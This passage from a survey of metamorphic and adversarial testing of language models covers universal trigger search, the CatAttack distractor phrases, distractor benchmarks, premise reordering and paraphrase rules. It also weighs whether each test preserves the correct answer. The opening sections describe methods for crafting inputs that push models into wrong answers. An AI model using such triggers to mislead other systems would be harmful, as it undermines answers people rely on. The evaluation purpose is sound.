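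Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for phrases that mislead a model when added to any input. Their program puts a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts, then estimates which replacement words would push the model's predictions towards a chosen wrong label. It bases this estimate on the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to a word's numerical representation would affect the output. For film reviews it found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

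Wallace and colleagues had to bar this search from using sentiment words because it might otherwise have put "amazing" in front of negative reviews, changing the model's answer by changing the sentiment. They still allowed negation words in natural language inference, and found that placing "nobody" before the hypothesis made one model label 99.43% of entailed hypotheses as contradictions. Many of those answers may have been right if "nobody" negates the hypothesis.

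Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, examined this problem in automatic fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They ran the same kind of search for each of the six possible label changes and looked at the three strongest triggers for each. Of these 18 words, 8 were negations such as "nothing", "neither" and "nowhere". Putting "none" in front of a claim that the evidence supports makes "refuted" a correct answer.

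They then changed the search so that it also favoured words that kept the claim's meaning similar, according to a separate model. Only 1 of the 18 strongest triggers was now a negation, but the attack was also much weaker. On supported claims that the search tried to turn into refuted ones, the fact-checker had an F1 of 0.938 without triggers, 0.060 with the original triggers and 0.702 with the new ones. Triggers that reversed the claim probably don't explain all of the difference between the original and new triggers, because the new requirement may also have excluded words that misled the model without reversing the claim.

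### CatAttack

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, applied the idea of universal triggers to maths problems and to reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Searching directly on such models is slow and expensive, so their method, CatAttack, uses a cheaper model as a stand-in:

1. The researchers collected 2,000 maths problems and removed the 382 that the stand-in, DeepSeek V3, already got wrong.
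2. For each of the remaining 1,618, OpenAI's GPT-4o added text before or after the problem. It also had to criticise its own revision and correct any change to the original problem.
3. DeepSeek V3 answered the revised problem, and another model compared the answer with the known solution. If the answer was still correct, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times.
4. The researchers gave the 574 successful revisions to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. It answered 114 of them incorrectly, judging by the original solutions.

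They then checked the successful attacks on R1 by hand and found that only 60% of the revised problems were consistent with the original. They also solved the revised problems themselves, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of the consistent ones. So only about 48% of the apparent successes, or roughly 55 of 114, were R1 errors on problems that were still consistent with the original. GPT-4o's self-criticism had failed to filter out many invalid revisions, and the search then selected for revisions that changed the model's answer.

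To avoid this, Rajeev and colleagues extracted three phrases that do not refer to any particular problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, another is the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third is a question about whether the answer could be around 175. A person needs to judge each phrase only once, so these phrases fit the idea of a metamorphic relation much better than a separate revision for each problem does.

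The researchers added the phrases to 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. Both rates roughly tripled, but for R1 that is only about seven more problems. The higher rates also count a problem as a failure if any of the three phrases caused an error, so the attack had three chances at each problem.

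Each phrase had a smaller effect on its own. For R1, the question about 175 doubled the error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, but the cat fact had no effect. For the smaller model, the cat fact multiplied the error rate by 1.24. These results do not match the abstract's claim that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

Even a fixed phrase can be relevant to some problems. In one of the paper's examples, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her investment in 10 months. Her monthly revenue must be $4,000, which covers the expenses and leaves $2,500 towards the investment. With the savings advice added, the model answered $4,625. Rajeev and colleagues present this as a successful attack, but $4,625 is exactly what Kim would need if she followed the advice and saved 20% of her monthly profit:

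(4,625 − 1,500) × 0.8 = 2,500

The advice is still better read as a general remark than as a description of what Kim does. But it is quite relevant to a problem about earnings, though it would be irrelevant in a geometry problem.

In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to write misleading hints for specific maths problems and to solve the problems despite those hints. Hints from a version with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points. During training, Zhang and colleagues marked answers against the original solution, assuming that the hint did not alter the problem. They rewarded the model according to how much each hint lowered accuracy, so a hint that altered the problem could receive as high a reward as one that was only misleading.

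### Distractor tests in 2026

Distractor tests often use maths problems because a program can easily check a numerical answer. *GSM-Symbolic*, a test built from grade-school problems, made the subject widely known. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), the *GSM-Symbolic* paper reported that adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

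*†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) compares three kinds of distractor in problems written in Bangla. One gives a quantity of the same kind of object but for another person or place. Another gives a different property of an object in the problem, such as its weight when the question is about how many there are. The third describes an event with no net effect, such as a cancelled purchase. GPT-4.1 and a human expert checked whether the answer stayed the same, and 3,685 of 3,750 problems passed.

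The models were fairly small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the distractors hurt all of them. The largest fall was from 53.7% to 13.0%. Two reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, even though they wrote much longer answers when distractors were present. Quantities that belonged to someone else caused the most errors, with error rates of 46% to 94% across model groups. The rates were 24% to 81% for other properties and 27% to 86% for events with no effect.

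Lee and colleagues also found that similar distractors were the most harmful. Alongside random text, they tested "hard negatives", which resemble the question but do not help to answer it. Some came from the original benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Automatic checks removed 2.7% of the samples because the distractor changed the question or gave away the answer. All seven models had their lowest average score with hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 48.0.

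These averages make the effect look larger than it was on a typical task. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. The largest fall was 80.6%, from 32.4 to 6.3, for a small model, mainly because its score on one task dropped to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the fall is about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

The effect of similarity also varied by task. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher with hard negatives (83.2) than with random documents (81.3). On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, it scored 81.0 with random documents but only 33.0 with hard negatives.

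Lee and colleagues then sorted all their pairs of questions and distractors by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Similarity is a plausible cause of the fall, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the most similar pairs were probably mostly hard negatives, which also differed from random text in style and source.

Distractors with nothing in common with the question can be almost harmless. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, a benchmark from November 2026, Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave 16 open-weight models a chain of four rules of the form "if A then B" and asked whether the conclusion was true. They mixed in up to 128 unrelated rules that used random strings as names. Several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, remained at 100% accuracy with 128 distractors. Three others fell to 80%, and one fell to 65% with only 64 distractors.

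A perfect score here means 20 correct answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. The correct answer was always "True", so a model that gave that answer every time would also have scored 20. Another part of the benchmark suggests that this matters. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a step in the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, although the instructions did not explain when to use that label. The seven models without special training in reasoning almost never used it and usually still answered "True". But gpt-oss-20b answered "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of these cases, so its perfect score with distractors was not just the result of always answering "True".

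### Closeness and safety

Distractors tend to cause the most errors when they closely resemble the question. An early sign of this came from AddSent, where one of Jia and Liang's models was more often right on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those it still answered correctly, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Changing one word of a short question leaves few others for the distractor to share, so the distractor may no longer look like an answer.

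But a sentence that closely resembles the question is also more likely to affect the correct answer. Consider this problem:

> A baker makes 24 rolls on Monday and 18 rolls on Tuesday. How many rolls does she make in the two days?

The answer is 42. A program could insert any of the following sentences before the question:

| Inserted sentence | What it shares with the problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
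| The town library has 6 floors. | Only the presence of a number | 42 |
| Her brother makes 6 rolls on Tuesday. | The action, the object and the day | 42 |
| She makes 6 rolls before breakfast on Tuesday. | The action, the object, the day and the person | 42 or 48 |

The sentence about the library is easy to ignore. The brother's rolls are more tempting to add, but they don't change the answer because the question asks only about the baker. The six rolls before breakfast could be part of Tuesday's 18 or additional to them, so the answer could be 42 or 48. A tester who kept 42 as the only label would count 48 as an error.

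The sentence about the brother is safe because it differs from the problem in a detail that the question depends on. AddSent uses the same principle when it changes names and numbers, and fails when the change doesn't alter the meaning, as with "Muslim" and "Islamic". A useful distractor should therefore share as much as possible with the question but differ in at least one way that clearly rules it out as part of the answer. It is hard to get a program to recognise such a difference in ordinary language.

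In formal logic, a program can guarantee that an inserted sentence is irrelevant. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generate reasoning problems from logical rules and ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. They make some distractors by copying a real rule and replacing one of its properties with a new one. For example, if a rule states that everything roasted and salted is popular, the distractor might state that everything roasted and imported is popular, where "imported" appears nowhere else in the problem.

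This rule looks relevant but cannot affect any conclusion about the original properties. Any situation that fits the original rules also fits the enlarged set if nothing in it is imported, so the new rule excludes nothing that was possible before. Zheng and colleagues then have a language model write the problem in ordinary English. To catch wording mistakes, a model translates the English back into logic, and a theorem prover checks that the answer is unchanged.

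Their results include more recent closed models than the other tests do. As the number of distractors rose from 0 to 20, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.65% to 98.78%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.94% to 76.56%.

Testers can measure a drop in accuracy as small as Gemini's only if almost every distractor is valid. In DAGGER, the checkers rejected 1.7% of the altered problems, although the prompts had asked for distractors that left the answer unchanged. That rate is about twice the drop in Gemini's accuracy, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. If a tester used unchecked distractors of that quality on a model as strong as Gemini, false alarms could outnumber the errors that the distractors caused.

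## Changing the order of words, clauses and sentences

Reordering a text adds nothing to it, so it can't introduce a new fact that conflicts with the correct answer, as a badly chosen distractor can. But it can lose information that the original order carried. Sentence order can show which event came first or what a pronoun refers to, and word order shows who did what to whom. Each kind of reordering therefore has its own condition for keeping the correct answer.

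### A map and a walk

Suppose a text consists of several statements and a question. Shuffling the statements is valid if the correct answer depends only on which statements the text contains, and not on their sequence. A list of facts about a map usually meets this condition:

> The library is north of the station. The bakery is east of the library. The school is north of the bakery. Is the school east or west of the station?

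Take every distance to be one block and put the station at (0, 0) on a grid. The library is then at (0, 1), the bakery at (1, 1) and the school at (1, 2), so the school is east of the station. Now shuffle the facts:

> The school is north of the bakery. The library is north of the station. The bakery is east of the library.

The school is still one block east and two blocks north of the station, as it is in all six possible orders. But the shuffled version is harder to follow because the first two sentences describe separate parts of the map, and a reader has to remember both until the third connects them.

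A sequence of movements is different:

> Mary went to the kitchen. Mary picked up the apple. Mary went to the garden. Where is the apple?

Readers assume that the sentences follow the order of events, so Mary carried the apple from the kitchen to the garden. The six orders give these answers:

| Order of events | Where the apple is |
|---|---|
| kitchen, apple, garden (original) | garden |
| apple, kitchen, garden | garden |
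| kitchen, garden, apple | garden |
| garden, kitchen, apple | kitchen |
| garden, apple, kitchen | kitchen |
| apple, garden, kitchen | kitchen |

The answer is whichever room Mary entered last. If a program picks one of the five new orders at random and keeps the label "garden", the label is wrong 60% of the time. Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes a question-answering rule that reverses the sentences and expects the same answer, which holds for the map example but not for the Mary example. Another rule in the catalogue changes the order of actions and expects a different answer.

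Adding a time to each sentence, as in "At nine o'clock Mary went to the kitchen", allows the sentences to be put in any order without changing the correct answer. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) overlooks this in an example meant to prove that the order of facts can matter. It gives three facts about a storm, labelled T-96, T-48 and T-12, and asks whether a port was right to restrict ships at T-12. According to the paper, the facts support "yes" in their original order and "premature" in reverse. But the labels fix the sequence of events however the facts are arranged, so the correct answer stays the same and a model that changed its answer would be making a mistake.

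### Words that point to other sentences

Facts without any sequence in time can also depend on their neighbours. Moving one sentence changes the answer in each of these cases:

- **A pronoun.** "The oven is in the kitchen. It is broken. The fridge is in the garage." The oven is broken, but if "It is broken" moves to the end, the fridge is.
- **"Then".** "Start with 5. Add 3. Then double the result." This gives 16. If the last two sentences change places, the result is 13.
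- **"The former".** "Ben ordered soup and salad. The former was cold. Mia ordered pasta and rice." The soup was cold, but if the second sentence moves to the end, the pasta was.

A program can reduce the risk by replacing pronouns with names and skipping texts that contain words such as "then" and "former", but it would still shuffle Mary's story, which contains no such word.

### Premise order in 2024

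In formal logic, a conclusion follows from a set of statements, called premises, if it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. This does not depend on the order of the premises, so shuffling them can't change what follows from them.

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models. Each problem gave facts about a person called Alice and rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and the model had to prove a conclusion from them. The conclusion was always true, but an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid, so a model could not score by always answering "true".

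They arranged the rules in the order in which a proof uses them, in the reverse order, and in several orders in between. These are the percentages of correct proofs for problems that needed 12 rules and contained no irrelevant ones:

| Model | Proof order | Order unrelated to the proof | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
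| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule did not yet apply, they often applied it anyway, using an invented fact. Adding irrelevant rules lowered accuracy further and increased the effect of rule order.

Chen and colleagues also reordered 220 grade-school maths problems, which required much more human work. They left out problems for which no other order kept the answer, such as those that recount events in sequence. They rewrote the rest by hand, sometimes changing a few words to keep the grammar correct. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These falls are probably larger than an average reordering would cause, because a program tried different orders until a model failed, and the researchers could use that order if it kept the correct answer.

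In one reordered problem, the answer depends on a few words. Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The reader learns only then that he lost 10 bills "while getting home". The loss came before the spending, so he had 40 bills left, spent 20, tripled the remaining $400 to $1,200 and ended up with 240 $5 bills. Chen and colleagues print 290 as the answer, which comes from subtracting the 10 bills at the end. That would be the natural answer without the words "while getting home". All four models failed this version after solving the original. Overlooking the order of events accounted for 45% of GPT-4-turbo's failures on problems it had originally solved.

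### Premise order in newer models

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with 20 rules based on formal logic. Five of these rules changed the premises. One reordered them, and the others repeated a premise, added an irrelevant one, merged two or split one. Together, the five rules made the models change their answers in 16.3% of tests on average, ranging from 10.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 21.9% for DeepSeek Reasoner. The effect of reordering alone could be larger or smaller.

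Some of the changed answers may also have been random. Jiang and Zhai (2026) checked for this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by sending some prompts twice unchanged. Their problems describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. GPT-4.1 changed its answer to 3.6% of the identical prompts and to 7.4% when the statements were reordered. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 6.3% and 8.9%. Randomness could therefore account for about half of the answers GPT-4.1 changed after reordering, and more than two thirds of those GPT-5 changed.

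Accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% before the shuffle and 93.2% after it, and GPT-5 scored 94.1% before and 93.6% after. This is consistent with the 2024 results. Jiang and Zhai had already shuffled the original statements, so they compared one random order with another, whereas the largest differences in 2024 were between the order of the proof and all other orders.

Order can also give away the answer. Each of these problems starts with a list of everyone's names, and an early version listed them in the same order as the line. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on that version and 77.3% once the names were shuffled. A drop in accuracy after shuffling can therefore mean that the model had been using the order as a clue.

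Shuffling can even improve performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave four models sets of logical conditions and asked whether all the conditions in each set could be true together. The order of the conditions significantly affected performance on every type of problem, but on one type the models did better with a random order. The paper attributes this to the original order, which put related conditions next to each other in a misleading pattern. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), changing the order of just two premises had a large effect. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise before the general one raised the score of Code Llama 13B, a small model, from 0% to about 80%, while GPT-4 Turbo did worse in that order.

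Longer reasoning removes most of the loss of accuracy on problems up to a certain size. Jiang and Zhai combined shuffling with rewording, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" could become "Bob is behind Amy". With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original problems and 99.4% on the altered ones for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original problems and 65.0% on the altered ones. The longer problems also mixed the two phrasings differently, so we can't attribute the larger drop to length or shuffling alone.

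*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) studies how models can answer mathematical problems correctly in every order while their internal representations still depend on the order.

### Multiple-choice options

The options of a multiple-choice question are alternatives, so their order should not matter either. But if the correct option moves from B to D, the correct letter changes too. A program must therefore compare the content of the chosen options, because comparing only the letters would produce a false alarm whenever a model correctly chose the same option under its new letter.

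Some options refer to other options by position. "Both A and B" becomes wrong when A and B move, and "none of the above" makes no sense at the top of the list. A program should rewrite these options or leave the question out.

Rotating the options can reveal whether a model prefers a particular position. With four options, moving each one down a place and the last one to the top produces four versions, and the correct option appears once in each position. A model that always picks the first option gets one version right. If the tester gives credit only for answering all four correctly, that model scores zero, and one that guesses at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit. According to Jiang and Zhai, the 2025 logic benchmark *DivLogicEval* uses rotation to check how reliable a model's answers are. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*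 also cites work by Lewis and Mitchell (2024) on how option order affects reasoning by analogy.

### Moving clauses and swapping the sides of "and"

An adverbial clause gives the time, reason or condition of an event. It can usually move to the front of a sentence if its joining word moves with it and it still applies to the same event. "Anna left because Ben arrived" means the same as "Because Ben arrived, Anna left." If a program swaps the two clauses but leaves "because" in the middle, the result is "Ben arrived because Anna left", which reverses cause and effect.

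Checking that the moved words still describe the same event is harder for a program. "Mia said that Tom resigned on Monday" most naturally gives the day of the resignation, whereas "On Monday, Mia said that Tom resigned" gives the day Mia spoke. Negation causes a similar problem. "Anna didn't leave because she was tired" can mean that she left for some other reason, but "Because she was tired, Anna didn't leave" means that she stayed.

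In logic, "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", and the same is true of "or". In English, "and" often also suggests a sequence or a cause. "Lena fell ill and left the company" suggests that she left because of her illness, while "Lena left the company and fell ill" does not. Swapping the two sides preserves the correct answer only if the question doesn't depend on the order of events or their cause.

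Cho and colleagues list a swap of this kind for sentiment analysis and expect the sentiment to stay the same. For this task, emphasis matters more than the order of events. Swapping the two sides of the review "The rooms were small but the staff were wonderful" gives "The staff were wonderful but the rooms were small." The facts are the same, but the review now ends on the complaint, and a reader might reasonably label it negative instead of positive.

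### Symmetric relations and the passive

Swapping two names in a sentence keeps its meaning if the relation between them is symmetric, which means it holds between B and A whenever it holds between A and B. Marriage is symmetric, so if Ana married Ben, Ben married Ana. (The swap fails when "married" means "performed the wedding", as in "the priest married the couple".) Hiring is not symmetric, so "Ben hired Ana" doesn't follow from "Ana hired Ben".

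The swapped sentence does not necessarily contradict the original, however. That requires an asymmetric relation, which can never hold in both directions. Hiring is neither symmetric nor asymmetric, since Ben might have hired Ana for another job. In natural language inference, this gives three different labels:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Ana married Ben. | Ben married Ana. | entailment |
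| Ana hired Ben. | Ben hired Ana. | neutral |
| Ana is older than Ben. | Ben is older than Ana. | contradiction |
| Ana hired Ben. | Ben was hired by Ana. | entailment |

The last hypothesis is in the passive voice. It swaps the names but also changes the verb, so Ana is still the employer. Similarly, "Bob is behind Amy" reverses both the names and the relation in "Amy is in front of Bob". Although these changes preserve the meaning, they can affect models more than shuffling does. When Jiang and Zhai reworded every statement this way without changing the order of the list, GPT-4.1 changed 19.8% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 18.6%.

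A 2018 paper, *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, used the passive to test whether models can identify who does what. A program found the verb, the actor and the object of the action, then turned "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A large umbrella is being used by a woman" and kept the original label. It also swapped the roles in the passive sentence, giving "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and labelled the result a contradiction.

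The program skipped verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", which usually describe something two people do to each other, and verbs followed by "with", as in "dance with". If a man is dancing with a woman, the woman is dancing with the man, so the swapped sentence would still be true. With these verbs excluded, the swapped sentence probably doesn't follow from the premise, but it doesn't necessarily contradict it. If a boy is pushing a girl, she may be pushing him as well. The label "contradiction" is therefore correct only if the action in the scene goes one way.

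Three models trained on ordinary examples got 81% to 84% of the passive sentences right but only 1% to 5% of the sentences with swapped roles. After training on altered examples, two of them got more than 98% of the swapped sentences right. But a model that saw only the hypothesis got 96% right, because a swapped hypothesis can be absurd whatever the premise, as when an umbrella uses a woman. Their high scores are therefore weaker evidence of grammatical skill than they seem.

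Swapping people's names produces more plausible sentences, such as "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name" instead of the reverse. The model given only the hypothesis got 16% of these right. The two models that had done well on the passive scored 62% and 75% after training on such swaps, although there were only 69 test examples.

A safe change to the passive must keep the roles, but keeping them isn't always enough. "Every student read one book" allows each student to have read a different book, but "One book was read by every student" suggests that they all read the same one. Skipping sentences with words such as "every" and "one" would be safer.

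### Shuffling words at random

The third model in the 2018 paper, Decomposable Attention, ignores word order by design. Even after the extra training, it correctly classified only 50% of the sentences with swapped roles, because it could not distinguish them from the correct passive. This model would score perfectly on a test that shuffled all the words and expected the same answer.

Shuffling a text's words and expecting the label to stay the same would not be a valid test for most tasks. Shuffling "The dog chased the cat" usually produces something like "chased the the cat dog", which states nothing that could be true or false, so there may be no correct answer. Occasionally it produces "The cat chased the dog", which is grammatical but means something else, so the correct answer may have changed. The original label is sure to stay correct only if it depends on which words occur and not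 on their order, as the topic of a text often does.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models are sensitive to word order. It used 100 shuffled versions of each premise and hypothesis, with no word in its original place, and left out very short sentences. For example, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". A model sensitive to word order might label every shuffled pair neutral or give all three labels equal probability.

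Instead, the models often kept their answers. RoBERTa, a leading model at the time, got 90.6% of the original pairs right. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the original label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. This is the paper's best-known result, but it is not strong evidence, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly pick the original label at least once in 100 attempts.

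Two other results are more convincing. For pairs it had originally labelled correctly, RoBERTa gave the same label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions, about twice what guessing would produce. It was also very confident in these labels, although the shuffled sentences were mostly meaningless.

Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 shuffled pairs for which RoBERTa had given the original label. The experts matched that label in 58% and 38% of cases. They could not have scored higher than RoBERTa because of how the pairs were chosen, but their scores show that the original label is hard, though not always impossible, to recover from the shuffled words. A model that keeps its answer may have reconstructed the sentence from its words, or it may never have used word order.

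A tester can still use random shuffling by changing the expected result. Under one rule in Cho and colleagues' catalogue, shuffling the words within a sentence should change the model's confidence. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs for which at least one shuffled version received the original label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. If the model now gave almost all shuffled text the same label, it would match about a third of the original labels, which is close to 32.8%.

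*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) trained models to give shuffled text an added label, "invalid". The paper also tested models on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a task where the correct answer after shuffling is usually known. A standard model accepted 114 of 967 sentences when they were shuffled in two-word pieces, and 185 when they were shuffled in three-word pieces. Nearly all of these acceptances should be errors, although a few sentences may have remained grammatical by chance.

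## Replacing words, rewriting sentences and using logic to predict the new answer

Inserting a sentence leaves every original statement in place, so a tester only has to make sure the addition doesn't change the correct answer. Replacing a word removes part of the original text, and the correct answer may have depended on that part. The tester therefore has to know that the old and new words don't differ in any way that matters for the task. This is hard to guarantee for a large number of texts, but for some replacements, the tester can use logic to predict the new answer.

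### Names, places and numbers

The simplest replacements swap a word for another of the same category. For their CheckList toolkit, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets sent to airlines, such as "San Jose" with "Denver", and expected the sentiment to stay the same. In November 2019, Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of these tests, Amazon's 14.8% and Microsoft's 7.0%. When the tests changed people's names instead, the failure rates were 15.1%, 9.1% and 2.4%, respectively. A changed answer counted as a failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1, which excludes small shifts between two nearly tied answers.

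The same swap can have a different effect in another task. One dataset contains pairs of questions from Quora, and a model has to decide whether the two are duplicates. If a program changes "Hillary Clinton" to "Nicole Perez" in both questions of a pair, the correct label stays the same. If it changes "Donald Trump" to "John Green" in only one of two duplicate questions about what India thinks of him, the questions are no longer duplicates. The language model BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that changed both questions and 35.1% of those that changed only one. Another model, RoBERTa, failed 9.4% and 30.1%.

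In question answering, the replaced word may itself be the answer. Take the text "Lena moved to Oslo in 2019" and the question "Where did Lena move?" Changing the year has no effect, but changing "Oslo" to "Bergen" makes "Bergen" the correct answer. A program can allow for this by making the same replacement s in the text, the question and the old answer:

f(s(x)) = s(f(x))

Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes several rules of this type, including one for numbers in a paragraph. But rules of this type have exceptions. If the question asks which country Lena moved to, replacing "Oslo" with "Paris" changes the answer from Norway to France, although neither country appears in the text.

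The catalogue also has a category swap for question answering, after which the answer should stay the same. When Cho and colleagues ran it on three large language models and four tasks, the failure rate was 37%, compared with an average of 18% for all their rules. Some of these failures are probably false alarms from questions whose answer was the replaced word.

Swapping names can also reveal bias. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the names swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The researchers knew the correct answers because they wrote the template, but a tester could find the same inconsistency without knowing the correct answers by swapping the two names and checking whether the model's answer switched too.

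### Synonyms

If two words meant exactly the same, replacing one with the other would be safe for almost any task. Few pairs are that close. Suppose a review contains this sentence:

> The hotel by the station has inexpensive furniture.

Replacing "inexpensive" with "cheap" doesn't change the correct answer to a question about where the hotel is, but it might reasonably lower a sentiment score, because "cheap" can also mean badly made.

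Many words also have several meanings, and a dictionary may supply a synonym for the wrong one. CheckList can reduce this risk by looking up synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and keeping only those that a language model also suggests for that place in the sentence. BERT and RoBERTa still failed about 13% of the synonym tests on real Quora questions. In one failure, the only change was from "organized religion" to "organised religion".

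Some replacements change the meaning but are still valid for the task. Another CheckList test replaces neutral words with other neutral words. For example, it changes "that" to "when" in a passenger's question about whether to be concerned that they are about to fly. This changes the question, but its sentiment is about the same. The five sentiment models failed between 9.4% and 16.2% of these tests.

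### Paraphrases and rules that people approve

A paraphrase can change most of a sentence at once. A program can produce paraphrases automatically by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the failure rate was 16% for back-translation, 17% for paraphrases by a language model and 19% for synonyms. All three figures may include false alarms.

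Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used back-translation to find short replacement rules that a person could review:

1. The program takes texts that the model answers correctly. It translates each one into French and Portuguese and back, and looks for paraphrases that change the model's answer.
2. It scores how close each paraphrase x′ is to the original x, using S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)). Here P(x′|x) is the probability that back-translating x produces x′. Dividing by P(x|x) is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases gives each of them a low probability.
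3. It turns the differences into candidate rules. The change from "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" suggests "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and "What NOUN → Which NOUN".
4. It keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the resulting sentences count as equivalent by this score. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
5. It selects a small set of rules that change many answers and overlap little.
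6. A person accepts or rejects each rule.

A model that answers questions about pictures got 3.9% of its previously correct answers wrong when "What" was changed to "Which" before a noun. None of its training questions began with "Which". Changing "color" to "colour" made another 2.2% wrong. Changing "is" to "was" reversed 4% of a film review classifier's correct answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules and review 20 automatic ones for each task. The rules people wrote turned about 3% of correct answers into wrong ones. The automatic rules they accepted did so for 14.2% of the picture questions and 10.9% of the film reviews. Reviewing was also faster than writing, taking about 10 minutes rather than 17 for picture questions and 5 rather than 13 for film reviews.

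The automatic score was not good enough to replace the reviewers. All of the rules had passed the 90% filter, but the reviewers accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 rules for reviews and only 8.7 for picture questions. One rejected rule removed "on" after a verb, which turned "What is on the background?" into "What is the background?"

A person's approval of a rule is also specific to the task. "Ray Charles was legendary" is as positive as "Ray Charles is legendary", so changing the tense is reasonable for film reviews. But it would be a poor rule for factual questions, because "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" can have different answers.

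Ribeiro and colleagues also used the most widely accepted rules to create extra training data. Retraining reduced the error rate on altered texts from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and to 3.4% for reviews, while accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

CheckList also relies on people, but mainly to come up with the tests. It gives them a list of language abilities to consider, such as handling negation or the order of events. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model thought of about 30 tests. About 20 were implemented, and the team found many previously unknown bugs. According to *AutoTestForge* (2025), researchers have since applied the approach to machine translation, hate speech detection and clinical text.

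### Taking a sentence apart and rebuilding it

In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023) wanted a single method of producing tests for several tasks. Their tool, NLPLego, removes a sentence's adjuncts, the parts it can lose and still be grammatical. In one example, it reduces a sentence to "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire", then adds the adjuncts back from left to right, saving the sentence at each step. It first puts "On May 3" at the front, then "that started as a kitchen fire" at the end.

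It can also replace a word in each adjunct with a synonym or with a word that a language model suggests. This gives a family of sentences, and the program knows which ones contain more detail than others. Ji and colleagues used these families differently for each task:

- **Reading comprehension.** The program rebuilds four sentences of a paragraph with synonyms in their adjuncts, but leaves alone any adjunct related to the question or the answer. The answer should stay the same.
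- **Sentiment analysis.** Adding an adjunct that the model itself considers positive should not make a sentence much more negative. A model called ERNIE 2.0 rated both "A movie" and "tv" as positive but "A tv movie" as negative.
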